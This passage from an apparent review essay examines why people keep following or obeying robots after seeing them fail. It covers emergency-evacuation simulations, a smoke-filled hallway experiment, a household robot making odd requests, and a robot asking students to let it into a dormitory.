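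Most of the people who stopped following the robot said it had performed poorly (15 of 18 in the bonus version and 25 of 29 in the emergency version). One participant ticked the box for trusting the robot, but explained that they had trusted it not to find the exit. These people had noticed and remembered the failure, and used it to predict what the robot would do next. The researchers' lists of reasons don't include anyone going back to the robot for lack of time to think.

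This result weakens the time-pressure explanation, but less than it seems to. Although participants knew they would be timed, they decided whether to use the robot before the clock started and could take as long as they liked. The maze results show that expecting a deadline does not make people disregard a failure, but not what happens when people have to decide in a hurry.

### An office evacuation with the clock running

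In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot guide online participants through a simulated office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. The participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off, that they would not survive unless they escaped quickly, and that they could take any path. They had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, but a marked emergency exit was about as close, and the main entrance was also open.

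This study mostly avoids the weakness of the mazes because participants chose their route by walking it as time ran down, though they might have settled on a plan while reading about the alarm. The robot's detour reduced following more here. In the emergency, 71% of the 56 people it had guided directly followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 it had taken on a detour.

The scenario closely resembles the smoke experiment, so it is a useful test of the idea that people don't count a robot's detour as evidence about its emergency guidance. In the office simulation, participants evidently did count it. Those who didn't follow the robot also found an alternative easily. Across all the study's conditions, 126 of these 149 people went to the nearby marked exit. Only 11 went back to the main entrance, which is unlike what people do in real fires.

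Other participants saw the same detour, but their robot then displayed a speech bubble with either an apology for taking so long or a promise to be a better guide. Some saw the message on reaching the meeting room, and it did not significantly increase the number who followed the robot, compared with a robot that had taken the detour and said nothing. Others saw it during the emergency, as they were deciding where to go, and they followed at roughly the same rate as participants whose robot had guided them well.

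Robinette and colleagues conclude that timing is critical, but the evidence is good for promises and weak for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), while the late apology did not do significantly better than the early one (p = 0.089), with only 34 people in each group. The promises also differed in wording. The early one referred to "next time", and the researchers suggest that this sounded less reliable because a next time might never come.

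The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered the robot's message. This removed inattentive people from the groups that received a message, but not from the groups that didn't.

People with 30 seconds to get out read the late messages and changed their route because of them, so they were not too rushed to process new information about the robot. An empty speech bubble did not have a significant effect (p = 0.11), which suggests that the words mattered and not just the attention the bubble drew. In another condition, the robot told people during the emergency, "This exit is closer." The exit was no closer than the marked one, but the message worked about as well as a promise, and people did not check it. They apparently believed that a robot that had just led them astray knew the building better than they did.

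People may start following a robot again even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), researchers measured trust repeatedly as people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. When the robot apologised after a scripted failure, people felt better about the interaction, but the apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable.

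### What hurry does to reliance

A deadline is therefore not enough to make people overlook a robot's failure, even when they have to choose their route before time runs out. It might still contribute, but neither the mazes nor the office study had a group with unlimited time, so nobody knows how many people would have followed the failed robot without a countdown. If 10% would have done so in the office study, the countdown more than doubled that share.

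Research on automated and AI advice does vary how much time people have. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, treats the effect of time pressure as settled. To validate the measure, its developers gave 40 people either one hour or four hours to build web applications, assuming that the one-hour group would rely on AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) regard the evidence as mixed, because some experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less.

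Their own results are mixed too. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. They scored reliance as the fraction of the gap that an expert's answer moved towards the AI's. An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and then answered 40% would score 0.5. Experts relied on the AI significantly more when their time was limited. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI and got it wrong. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

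Time pressure may make people rely more or less on a machine, depending on what they see or decide first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to drop their initial decision and accept an AI's recommendation when they had *more* time. Rosbach and colleagues cite another, on predicting students' performance, in which people with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Both results make sense if hurried people stick with whatever they started from. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey had people screen X-rays of luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds. They found that an automated aid could offset some of the harm done by time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment.

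If this is right, hurry could have had opposite effects in the office study and the smoke experiment. Participants in the office study had to say whether the robot had guided them well, and explain their answer, before they heard about any alarm. Most of those who had taken the detour said it had not, so they had already written down a low opinion of the robot when the emergency began. In the smoke experiment, people opened a door and found a robot pointing the way, possibly before they had thought about where to go.

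Time pressure can also make people worse at judging advice without making them rely on it more. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. They decided correctly less often when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. More information about the automation generally helped but did not cancel out the effect of the shorter time. This result is closer to the evidence needed to support the time-pressure explanation, because it concerns how well people tell good guidance from bad.

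Removing time pressure doesn't make people abandon a tool that fails, either. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants had no deadline, and their average bid to use an AI tool fell only gradually as errors increased, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

### From the screen to the smoke

In the smoke experiment, all 13 people whose robot had taken a detour followed it, compared with 31 of 60 people in the emergency maze. If the two groups were equally inclined to follow a failed robot, a split this lopsided would occur about six times in 10,000 (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0006). For the office simulation, whose story was more like the smoke experiment's, the probability is below one in a million. The smoke experiment's small size can't explain the gap. But the researchers did not randomly assign people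 to a simulation or a real hallway, and the experiments differed in many ways.

| | On screen | In the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | An image | A machine in the hallway |
| Danger | Text and a countdown | An alarm, and smoke that people could smell |
| Choice | Mazes: a direct question about using the robot. Office: told to take any path | Nobody mentioned a choice |
| Experimenter | Nowhere near | In the building |
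| Opinion of the robot | Questions about its guidance straight after the failure | A survey about robots |
| Earlier failure | Mazes: cost the bonus or a "life". Office: a detour | A detour |
| Other ways out | Mazes: none that people knew. Office: a marked exit about as close | The front door, with smoke on the way |
| Participants | Online workers, average age about 31 | Mostly college students |

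Two of these differences are unlikely to explain why people stopped following the robot. The failures in the mazes had serious consequences, but the detour in the office barely inconvenienced people and they still stopped following the robot. An easy alternative can't be essential either, because nearly half of the people in the emergency maze stopped following the robot even though they had no idea where the exit was.

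The robot's physical presence is a more likely explanation. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, cited in Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), people were less willing to carry out odd requests, such as throwing textbooks in the trash, when the robot appeared on video instead of in the room. Better understanding doesn't explain the effect of presence. The 2016 paper, *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, describes a study in which 64 people saw robots give directions in animations, another 64 saw them on video and 48 saw them in person. People understood a robot with arms and a display equally well in all three settings. When the robot had only arms, people who saw it in person understood it less well, mainly because they were standing against a wall when it told them to turn around.

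The stress caused by real smoke could narrow people's attention to the robot. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that people sitting safely at home are unlikely to feel the adrenaline of an emergency. Their participants still took the task seriously. One wrote about needing to get out of a burning building, while others compared the task to going for a high score in a video game. Almost everyone who had failed to survive the first maze vowed to survive the second. Players who lose a round tend to try something different in the next, which may have led some participants to stop following a robot they would have kept following in a real building.

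The way the simulations presented the choice seems at least as important. Asking people whether they want the robot makes it obvious that they can go without it. The office study was less direct, but it told participants that they could take any path and that their payment did not depend on which one they took, which would have reassured anyone worried about spoiling the experiment. Nobody gave participants in the smoke experiment such permission, and many of them paid attention only to the robot. The contrast therefore fits two of the explanations, attention fixed on the robot and deference to the experimenter, but cannot distinguish between them. Researchers could easily test whether permission matters by repeating the smoke experiment and telling half of the participants beforehand that they may leave by any route if anything unexpected happens.

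Robinette and colleagues admit they don't know which setting better reflects how people would treat a robot in a real fire. They compare the settings by what people did after the robot failed, but people whose robot had worked well also behaved differently between the two. In the office simulation 71% of them followed it, and in the smoke experiment all 13 did (one-sided p ≈ 0.02). So something about the smoke experiment probably made people more willing to follow any robot, and the resulting ceiling effect could hide a loss of confidence as large as the one in the simulation.

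## A household robot that made mistakes and then asked odd favours

People in each of the Georgia Tech experiments faced an emergency, a deadline or both. Participants in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) faced neither. They were guests in a house, and the robot asked them for favours.

The experiment took place in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a realistic home that the university uses for research. Forty people aged 19 to 60 took part, one at a time. Each played a visitor who had come to make lunch and eat it with a friend. The friend was out, so the visitor dealt with the friend's robot assistant. For one group, the robot worked properly, doing what the visitor selected and driving smoothly to its destination. For the other group, it got a selection wrong and occasionally set off in the wrong direction.

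After the guests had seen how well the robot worked, it made four requests. It asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters from the dining table, then to pour orange juice into a plant. Next it invited them to pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and then gave them the password to the friend's account. The errors came before the requests, so they were prior failures, like the detour in the smoke experiment.

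### Lower ratings, similar behaviour

Guests who had dealt with the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Similarly, some people in the bonus maze went back to a robot they said they did not trust. The guests faced no danger or deadline, so people can comply with a robot they have seen fail even without those pressures.

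Part of the gap between trust and compliance may come from how the researchers measured them. A rating scale can pick up a small loss of trust, but people either comply with a request or refuse it. Trust can therefore fall without changing what anyone does, as may have happened in the smoke experiment.

The sample was also too small to rule out a fairly large difference in behaviour. If each group had 20 people and 18 of those with the working robot agreed to a request, as few as 12 of those with the faulty robot could have agreed without the difference being statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.065).

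On the other hand, a ceiling effect is less likely to have masked the influence of the robot's errors here than in the smoke experiment. Guests' willingness to comply depended significantly on whether they could undo what the robot asked for, so some of them must have refused something. For those requests, at least, the robot's errors could have affected how many guests complied.

A guest can take letters back out of a bin, but can't get orange juice back out of a plant pot. In the risk equation, an act that nobody can undo raises L, the loss if the robot is wrong. The robot's errors should have raised p, the chance that it is wrong, but the guests' decisions responded to L and hardly at all to p.

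This reading is tentative because the four requests differed in other ways too. The robot gave a reason for using the laptop, looking up a recipe, which made sense for someone about to cook lunch. The requests also came one after another, and a guest who had already thrown away the post might have found it awkward to object to the next request. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a small student replication by Kannan, Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises the original finding as less cooperation when a task was irrevocable or possibly harmful, and pouring juice into a plant is both.

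The friend who stood to lose from the guests' compliance was fictional. One reviewer of the Hertfordshire experiment objected that trust requires people to have something at stake, a condition that Wagner and colleagues also include in their definition. The guests had very little at stake, so their compliance is poor evidence that they trusted the robot, though it may show that they were willing to follow instructions.

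People seem to become more careful when they would bear the loss themselves. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply, and why. One robot was roughly human in shape and the other was a small box on wheels.

| Request in the video | Would comply with the humanlike robot | Would comply with the box on wheels |
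|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot to the fire assembly point | 93% | 79% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |
| Hand over a driving licence or other ID | 25% | 38% |

These are answers about imaginary situations, and neither robot had malfunctioned. Still, most people said they would refuse to give a robot their own ID, while many said they would unplug somebody else's equipment if a robot asked. The Hertfordshire requests are more like unplugging the equipment than handing over an ID.

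### Whether the errors had anything to do with the requests

Guests may also have thought the robot's mistakes were irrelevant to its requests. Driving in the wrong direction suggests that a robot navigates badly, but whether to throw away the letters depends on what the friend wants, which a clumsy robot could still report correctly. A guest who thought this way could give the robot a low rating for reliability on the questionnaire and still do as it asked without contradiction. The wrongly executed selection is more relevant, because a robot that mixes up one instruction could mix up another.

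A better test would use a failure that closely resembles the request. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) includes a suitable video, in which a robot puts a reusable thermos in the trash instead of a water bottle. If a robot did that in front of a guest and then asked them to throw away a friend's unopened post, the guest would have an obvious reason to refuse. If guests still complied as often as they did with a robot that had made no mistakes, it would be much harder to argue that they saw the error as irrelevant.

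The one attempt to compare the two kinds of failure directly is *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), in which people worked with a robot that had previously failed at either a related task or an unrelated one. The researchers expected more trust after the unrelated failure and found weak signs of it, but they had only nine participants.

### What the guests said

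In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) sorted the guests' written explanations into three categories, which could overlap. Twenty-six of the 40 guests (65%) described taking orders or following instructions without thinking, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". One had found a request odd but "did not question the decision". Eight (20%) mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave like this, and six (15%) expressed regret.

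Salem and colleagues conclude that most participants followed the robot blindly. This fits poorly with their finding about irrevocable acts, because people who were following blindly would have poured the juice as readily as they threw away the letters. Perhaps participants followed instructions by default and stopped to think only when the damage looked permanent.

The autopilot category also covers more than one explanation for compliance. A guest who wrote "I felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions" may have been obeying the robot, or may have thought the study required it. Some guests mentioned Milgram's obedience experiments, which suggested to the researchers that these guests saw the robot as having some authority. Others saw it as an extension of the researcher or programmer, operated by remote control, so for them deferring to the robot meant deferring to the experimenter.

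The eight people who mentioned the experiment are probably an undercount. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether being in a study had affected anyone's decision, so the eight are only those who brought it up unprompted. In later interviews, some guests admitted that they would have done anything the robot asked because they were absorbed in the novelty of the situation. Similarly, people in the mazes most often gave curiosity as their reason for going back to a failed robot.

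One participant expected a robot always to give the right answer because somebody had programmed it "to do the right thing". This participant was trusting the programmers, and a few wrong turns by the robot would do little to weaken that trust. The password might have strengthened it, since a friend who trusts a robot with a password has presumably also told it what to do in the house. But the guests learned the password only at the last request, after they had decided about the letters and the plant.

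### The experimenter in the background

The researchers had made the setting as natural as they could, but the guests knew that the house belonged to a university and that the study had approval. They could reasonably assume that nobody would let them destroy anything important, and that somebody had put the letters on the table to see what they would do with them.

In the Carnegie Mellon replication, students had a robot fetch household objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then tell participants where to put them. People complied about as often whether or not the robot had made mistakes. However, those with the faultier robots hesitated more, and when the instructions were risky, such as throwing away a full bottle of dish soap, they often looked to the people running the study for confirmation. With so few participants, this is little more than an anecdote, but it shows how doubts about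 a robot can affect behaviour without changing how many people comply.

Researchers can reduce the experimenter's influence by having the robot make its request after the study appears to be over. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants had finished a computer task, been told that the experiment had ended and were waiting for their course credits when a robot came in. It carried a tablet with an invitation to fill in a voluntary questionnaire of 300 questions, and the researchers counted how many questions participants agreed to answer. But participants were still on university premises and waiting for their credits, so they probably still felt some pressure to help. Other researchers have gone further by sending a robot to people who did not know they were in a study.

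An earlier experiment suggests that deference to the experimenter is not the only influence on how people respond to odd requests. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) found that people were more willing to throw textbooks in the trash for a robot in the room than for one on a screen. Both groups knew they were taking part in a study, and the experimenter had presumably set out the books for both. If people had complied only to please the experimenter, the screen would probably not have made so much difference.

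A real robot next to a real bin may make it clearer that the researchers mean the request seriously, while someone watching a screen might suspect a mistake. But the simpler reading is that a robot's presence adds some social pressure, which would also have affected people in the Robot House and the smoke-filled hallway. The robot in the textbook experiment had not malfunctioned beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether that pressure outweighs the effect of a failure.

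### When errors lower reported trust

In the Hertfordshire experiment, the ratings fell but behaviour stayed much the same. In more recent experiments, which measure trust before and after an error or compare different robots, even the ratings do not always fall.

Ratings of a robot's trustworthiness and reliability fall consistently when everyone has to notice the error. Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, had 51 people work with an industrial robot arm on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. The robot showed people which disc to move and where to put it. It made no mistakes for three puzzles, then indicated a wrong position. Participants had a printed list of the correct moves and were told to press an emergency button if the robot departed from it. After the error,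 their average trust fell from about 85 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their rating of the robot's reliability fell from about 94 to 66.

That is a large drop for one mistake, but 64 is still well above the middle of the scale. A person could lose 20 points of trust and still trust the robot enough to follow its next instruction. Roesler did not measure whether people would follow it, because the study's instructions told them exactly what to do when the robot went wrong.

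Roesler also compared a mistake that broke the rules of the puzzle, by putting a larger disc on a smaller one, with a mistake that did not. Trust fell by a similar amount either way, but we can't conclude much from this about whether the kind of error matters, because participants found the two mistakes about equally understandable. The size of an error does seem to matter. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, a storyboard study from Hertfordshire, found that bigger errors by a domestic robot went with a bigger loss of trust.

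Many people miss a robot's error when they have no emergency button to press. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to guess which of six coloured squares a robot arm was about to reach for. For 28 of them, the robot's screen showed eyes or arrows that pointed to the target. Trust rose after the second of three rounds, even though the eyes or arrows had pointed to the wrong square twice in that round.

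Only nine of the 28 noticed the errors, so this is weak evidence of forgiveness. The study's other 14 participants had a robot with a blank screen, which could not give a false cue, and their trust rose in much the same way. Trust had also fallen after the first round, in which the robot made no errors. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suspect that people mistook the arm's normal curved path for a malfunction and then got used to it. One participant thought the robot was "faking" a movement towards the wrong target.

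Most people in the smoke experiment recognised the detour as a mistake, and the faulty robot's ratings fell in the Hertfordshire experiment, so unnoticed errors can't explain either result. But unnoticed errors are a reason to be careful with any study that reports that people still trusted a robot after a failure without checking that they noticed the failure.

Errors may also be easier to overlook in a robot that drives around. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, people trusted faulty robots less than ones that did their tasks correctly, and the difference was larger for a robot that handled objects than for a mobile one. The researchers speculate that people were more caught up in watching the mobile robot move. Each participant met both correct and faulty versions, which makes a fault stand out more than it would to a guest at Hertfordshire, who met only one.

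Lost trust can come back if the robot starts working again. Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025), in *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, had nine people move foam blocks with a motorised gripper worn on one arm. In the middle third of the experiment, the gripper sometimes stopped before closing. People could finish the grasp by bending their wrist, and they dropped hardly any more blocks than before, but they trusted the device less. Once the errors stopped, their trust returned to its earlier level.

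Participants could have used their wrists to help close the gripper at any time. Even after several failures, when their reported trust had fallen, they waited for the motor to stop on each new grasp before deciding whether to step in. When the gripper became reliable again, they went back to leaving everything to it. This was sensible, because they could see at once whether it had failed and quickly correct it. A person following a robot through a burning building may discover a mistake too late to correct it.

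The recovery depended on the errors stopping. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* describes a University of Michigan study of 240 people in which participants lost trust in a robot co-worker after three mistakes, and no apology, explanation, denial or promise restored it.

Noticing a robot's errors is not always enough to lower trust in it. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes bearing the key to a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to, and, independently, was either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed people on their own searches, hopped when they found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when they didn't.

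The students then solved nine visual puzzles. Before they answered each one, the dog walked over to the answer it recommended. It was right on the three easiest puzzles and wrong on five of the others. Manor and colleagues counted how often the students chose the dog's wrong answers. When the dog had searched badly, students followed its wrong answers more often if it was attentive than if it was aloof (p = 0.05). Students with an attentive dog that had searched badly followed it, and said they trusted it, about as much as students whose dog had searched well.

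The students rated the bad searcher as less competent, so they had generally noticed that it searched poorly. Those with the attentive dog forgave it. Some said that they made mistakes too, and others took its social behaviour as a sign of sophistication. When the dog was aloof, 70% of the students expressed little trust in it, and one had "lost all confidence" once it got something wrong.

In this experiment, unlike in the Hertfordshire study, trust ratings and behaviour changed together. The puzzle answers are an imperfect measure of compliance, since students could have picked some of the same wrong answers without the dog, but that would have been equally true in every group.

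The more important difference is that failure at one task reduced trust in the dog during another. Every dog gave the same recommendations in the puzzles, so the lower trust in the aloof dog that had searched badly must have come from the search. This counts against the idea that people judge each of a robot's functions separately. However, the researchers had told the students that the dog was still in training for both tasks, which may have encouraged them to judge it as having one overall level of ability. The sign on the Georgia Tech robot gave people the opposite cue, because it named emergencies as the robot's real job.

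## A robot asking to enter a student dormitory

The people who followed faulty robots in the smoke-filled hallway and the Robot House knew they were taking part in research. Experiments from the 1960s suggest that people can be willing to do a great deal just because they know this.

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes an experimenter who asked some acquaintances for a favour and others to take part in a brief experiment. When they agreed, the experimenter told them to do five push-ups. Those asked for a favour typically replied "Why?", while those asked to join the experiment typically replied "Where?"

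Orne's laboratory then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it or soon give up. The experimenter gave each person a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watch and promised to return eventually. People were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, people picked up a card after each sheet that told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still carried on for several hours, and explained afterwards that they had thought the task was an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they show how readily people assume that an experimenter has a good reason for asking.

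### Snakes, acid and a staged fire

People make a similar assumption about danger. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) asked students at the University of Sydney to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. The students did not know that a sheet of glass protected them from the snake, or that the experimenter swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before they threw it.

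Earlier researchers had attributed such behaviour to hypnosis. Five of the six hypnotised students attempted every task, but so did all six who were only pretending. The experimenter treated six ordinary students as if they would naturally comply, and five of them attempted both acid tasks. Nearly all who complied said they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some assumed somebody had removed the snake's venom, and others that the acid wasn't real.

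But feeling safe was not enough to make people comply. With another group of six, the experimenter acted as if he expected them to refuse, and only one attempted the acid tasks. Orne and Evans also showed the tasks to university colleagues outside the experiment, and all of them refused even to take out the coin.

A staged fire on a university campus resembles the Sydney experiment in both respects. Volunteers can reasonably assume the smoke is harmless, as some in the smoke experiment did. They had also agreed to follow a robot as part of the study, so seeing the same robot outside the door with its arms pointing gave them a strong hint about what to do next. This would explain why the earlier detour made no difference, since the robot's poor sense of direction didn't change what the researchers seemed to want.

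But deference could explain the opposite result almost as well. Orne points out that people also look for clues in the procedure. A participant who watched the robot circle the wrong room might have guessed that the researchers wanted to see whether people would stop following it, and left by the front door to oblige them. Orne expects people to behave less uniformly when the purpose of an experiment is unclear, because they form different guesses about it. That would fit the mixed behaviour of the six people whose robot pointed to a dark room, but so would several other explanations.

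Orne suggests testing this by describing the whole procedure to people who have not been through it, then asking what they think the experiment is about and how they would behave. If most students said that the researchers in the smoke experiment wanted people to follow the robot, even after a detour, deference would be a much more plausible explanation. If they were divided, it would be hard to see how deference could have led all 26 participants to follow it.

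### Seventy-two encounters at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Over 11 evenings in March 2016, they placed a small TurtleBot robot at two Harvard dormitories, next to a door that opened only with a swipe card. As people approached, it asked, "Would you let me in?" If they walked on towards the door, it added "Please!" A hidden operator controlled the robot, which could get through only if somebody held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair access.

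Students had reasons to refuse the robot. Signs at the doors told them not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier they had all received an email warning about thieves who got in that way. In some trials the robot asked to leave the building instead, which should have worried people less. In others the researchers disguised it as a delivery robot from an invented company called Robot Grub. It carried a box of cookies from a local shop and said it was making a delivery.

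The study included 108 people in 72 encounters, 47 of them with individuals and 25 with groups of two to five.

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Individuals helped the plain robot leave the dormitory at twice the rate they let it in, but the difference was not statistically significant. Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to do one as the other. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison of 26 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. Security concerns may well have influenced people's decisions.

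The disguise had a much clearer effect. In an undergraduate thesis on the same experiment, Booth (2016) reports p = 0.0008 for its effect on individuals. People who met the plain robot often said they could not tell what it was for. Almost everyone who met the delivery robot said it was delivering cookies, and nobody gave uncertainty about its purpose as a reason for helping or refusing.

With no experimenter in view, a label and a prop persuaded students that the robot had a legitimate reason to be in the building. This makes it more plausible that the words "Emergency Guide Robot" influenced people in the smoke. The cookie-delivery label gave students a reason for the robot's request. It can't have worked by making the robot an authority, because a delivery robot has no rank.

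### Why groups let it in

Groups were much more likely than individuals to let the plain robot in (p = 0.0086 in Booth's thesis). Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by being in company and kept their doubts to themselves. Diffusion of responsibility could make groups more likely to let the robot in, but it could also leave each person waiting for somebody else to hold the door.

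Simple arithmetic may account for part of the difference, since a group lets the robot in if just one member holds the door and nobody objects. If each person independently had a 3 in 16 chance of helping, the chance that at least one of two people would help is

1 − (13/16)² ≈ 0.34

That is well below the 71% that Booth and colleagues observed, even allowing for the few larger groups. But 3 out of 16 gives only a rough estimate of the rate for individuals. If the true rate were 35%, which the data don't rule out, a pair would let the robot in 58% of the time, and it would not be surprising for 10 of 14 groups to do so.

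Groups also seemed to have more fun. They often laughed and talked about how cool the robot was, while individuals typically walked past warily or held the door and waited. One student admitted letting the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. A robot at the door may be more entertaining with friends around, in which case the higher rate for groups has little to do with responsibility.

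Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, found a similar pattern in a university library, where a robot led students to an apparently private room with an unlabelled package. Only 2 of the 11 students who were alone took the package inside, while both groups did. Two groups are too few to add much evidence. As in the dormitories, the group members were also friends, and strangers in a burning building might influence one another differently.

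### The people who thought of a bomb

In 15 of the 72 encounters, seven of them with groups, somebody said at the time or in the interview afterwards that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it through the door anyway in 13 of those 15. When nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped in 29 of 57. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the preceding four years, and Booth and colleagues did not think the people who mentioned a bomb were joking.

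The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.078), and the interviews may have exaggerated it, so the result is weak evidence that fear of a bomb made people more helpful. People declined to be interviewed in 18 encounters. If those who had refused the robot were more likely to decline, a smaller share of them had the chance to mention a bomb. The questions may also have prompted some helpers to think of a bomb only after they had let the robot in. In describing their methods, Booth and colleagues write that they asked helpers about their concerns or hesitations, and refusers why they had refused, though elsewhere they suggest that everyone heard both questions.

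Even people who thought of a bomb while at the door may not have considered one likely. In the risk equation, the loss L would be enormous, but someone who put the probability p at one in ten million could hold the door without being reckless. Booth and colleagues did not ask how likely people thought a bomb was. They suggest that students may have left the problem to the guards and staff employed to look after them, although no participant gave this as a reason.

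Harvard's engineering school reported that Booth was troubled that only one person had stopped to consider whether the robot was allowed in. In one group, somebody asked the robot whether it had "swipe", meaning an access card. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in.

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust. By the narrower definition, a person overtrusts the robot only if they misjudge its abilities or the risk, and many people hold doors out of politeness, for humans as well as robots. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

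### Compliance without an experimenter in sight

In the dormitory experiment, people who did not know they were in a study let the robot in on 37 of the 61 occasions when it asked to enter. People can therefore comply with a robot's odd request without deferring to a visible experimenter. Such deference might still explain why people followed a robot in the smoke, since holding a door for a robot is a small courtesy, while following one away from a familiar exit could put their lives at risk.

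Thirteen of the 16 individuals who met the plain robot on their way in did not help it. One of them backed away and went in by another door about 20 metres away, and another shouted for the security guard. No one refused like this in the main smoke experiment. The requests were too different to compare directly, but the low rate of helping among individuals is what one would expect if taking part in a study makes people more compliant.

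In eight encounters somebody suspected that a person had staged the situation as a prank, and they helped the robot in only three of them. People who thought a human was operating the robot were more likely to talk to it than people who thought it was autonomous, but not significantly more likely to help it. Neither result suggests that students helped the robot because they were deferring to a hidden person, though the numbers are small.

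A university setting can influence people even when no experimenter is present. Harvard students who find a research robot outside their dormitory might reasonably guess that it belongs to a laboratory or a classmate and that somebody has approved it. One student ran to a guard who knew about the study and let the student and the robot in, which would have confirmed the guess.

When Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply with an unfamiliar robot, several invented an official role for it. One, imagining a fire, "would take a chance that the robot is part of the organisation". In a separate online survey of 50 people, the share who would hand the robot their ID rose from 26% to 38% when they learned that a security specialist had deployed it. The share who would follow it in a fire was already 94% and barely changed.

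Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tried the locked-door test off campus, in a building in central Ghent, Belgium. Staff had strict instructions not to let anybody into the secure area. Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked passers-by to hold the door, and 40% of about 20 people let it in. When it carried a pizza at lunchtime, it got in every time, in about a dozen encounters. The pattern closely matches Harvard's, but the building housed a technology incubator and a microelectronics institute, so a robot could have seemed to belong there too.

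### A field test with a prior failure

Nobody at Harvard or in Ghent had seen the robot malfunction, so the dormitory experiment can help explain why people comply with robots, but not why seeing one fail so often makes little difference. To study that, researchers would have to randomly assign unsuspecting people to watch a robot either work or fail, and then have the robot ask them for something.

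A request to enter would need care as a test of trust, because a failure can make a robot look as though it needs help. If the robot then asks someone to hold a door, sympathy could cancel out any loss of trust. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street study in which passers-by stepped in 29 times in 15.5 hours to help a robot resolve its uncertainties. Directions would make a better test. A robot could lead museum visitors to a gallery, either directly or by a pointless detour, and later point them down an unmarked corridor when they wanted the exit. Some visitors would have to ignore even a robot that had worked well, or a ceiling effect would hide the influence of the detour.

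Testing whether a malfunction makes people less likely to let the robot in would require many people, each tested alone. Suppose that 76% let in a robot that has worked, the same share of individuals who let in the delivery robot, and that a failure lowers this to 50%. Researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Booth and colleagues met only 47 individuals across all their conditions, and had to exclude about ten people who had already heard about the robot.

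Ethics rules allow some field tests without prior consent. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a study of robotic trash barrels in New York plazas in which the researchers asked people for consent only after they had interacted with a robot. The rules allowed this because the study posed minimal risk. A wrong turn in a museum would probably meet that standard, but a fake fire would not, so a field test could remove the experimenter only if it also left out the emergency.

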